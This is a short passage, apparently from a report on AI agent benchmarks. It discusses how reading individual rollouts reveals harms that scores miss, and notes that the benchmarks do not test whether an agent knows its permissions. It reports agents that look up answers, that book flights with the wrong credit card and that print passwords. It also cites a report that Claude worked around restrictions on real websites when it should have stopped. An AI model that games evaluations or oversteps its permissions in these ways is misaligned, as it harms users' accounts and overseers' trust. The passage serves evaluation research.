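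Reading the records of individual attempts can reveal harmful actions that are not reflected in the score. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 rollouts on nine benchmarks, which did not include ALFWorld, WebShop or AppWorld, and used a language model to help inspect the rollouts from four of the nine. Besides the agents that looked up answers, they found some that booked flights with the wrong credit card. *DRACO*'s findings about printed passwords suggest that the same kind of inspection would work for AppWorld.

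The environments also don't test whether an agent can tell what it is allowed to do. Each task comes from one user, whose request determines the agent's permissions, and AppWorld's standard prompt rules out asking for confirmation. An agent that stops because it isn't sure it has permission can't succeed in any of the three, though outside such tests stopping is sometimes the right choice. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by finding a way around a restriction when it should have stopped.
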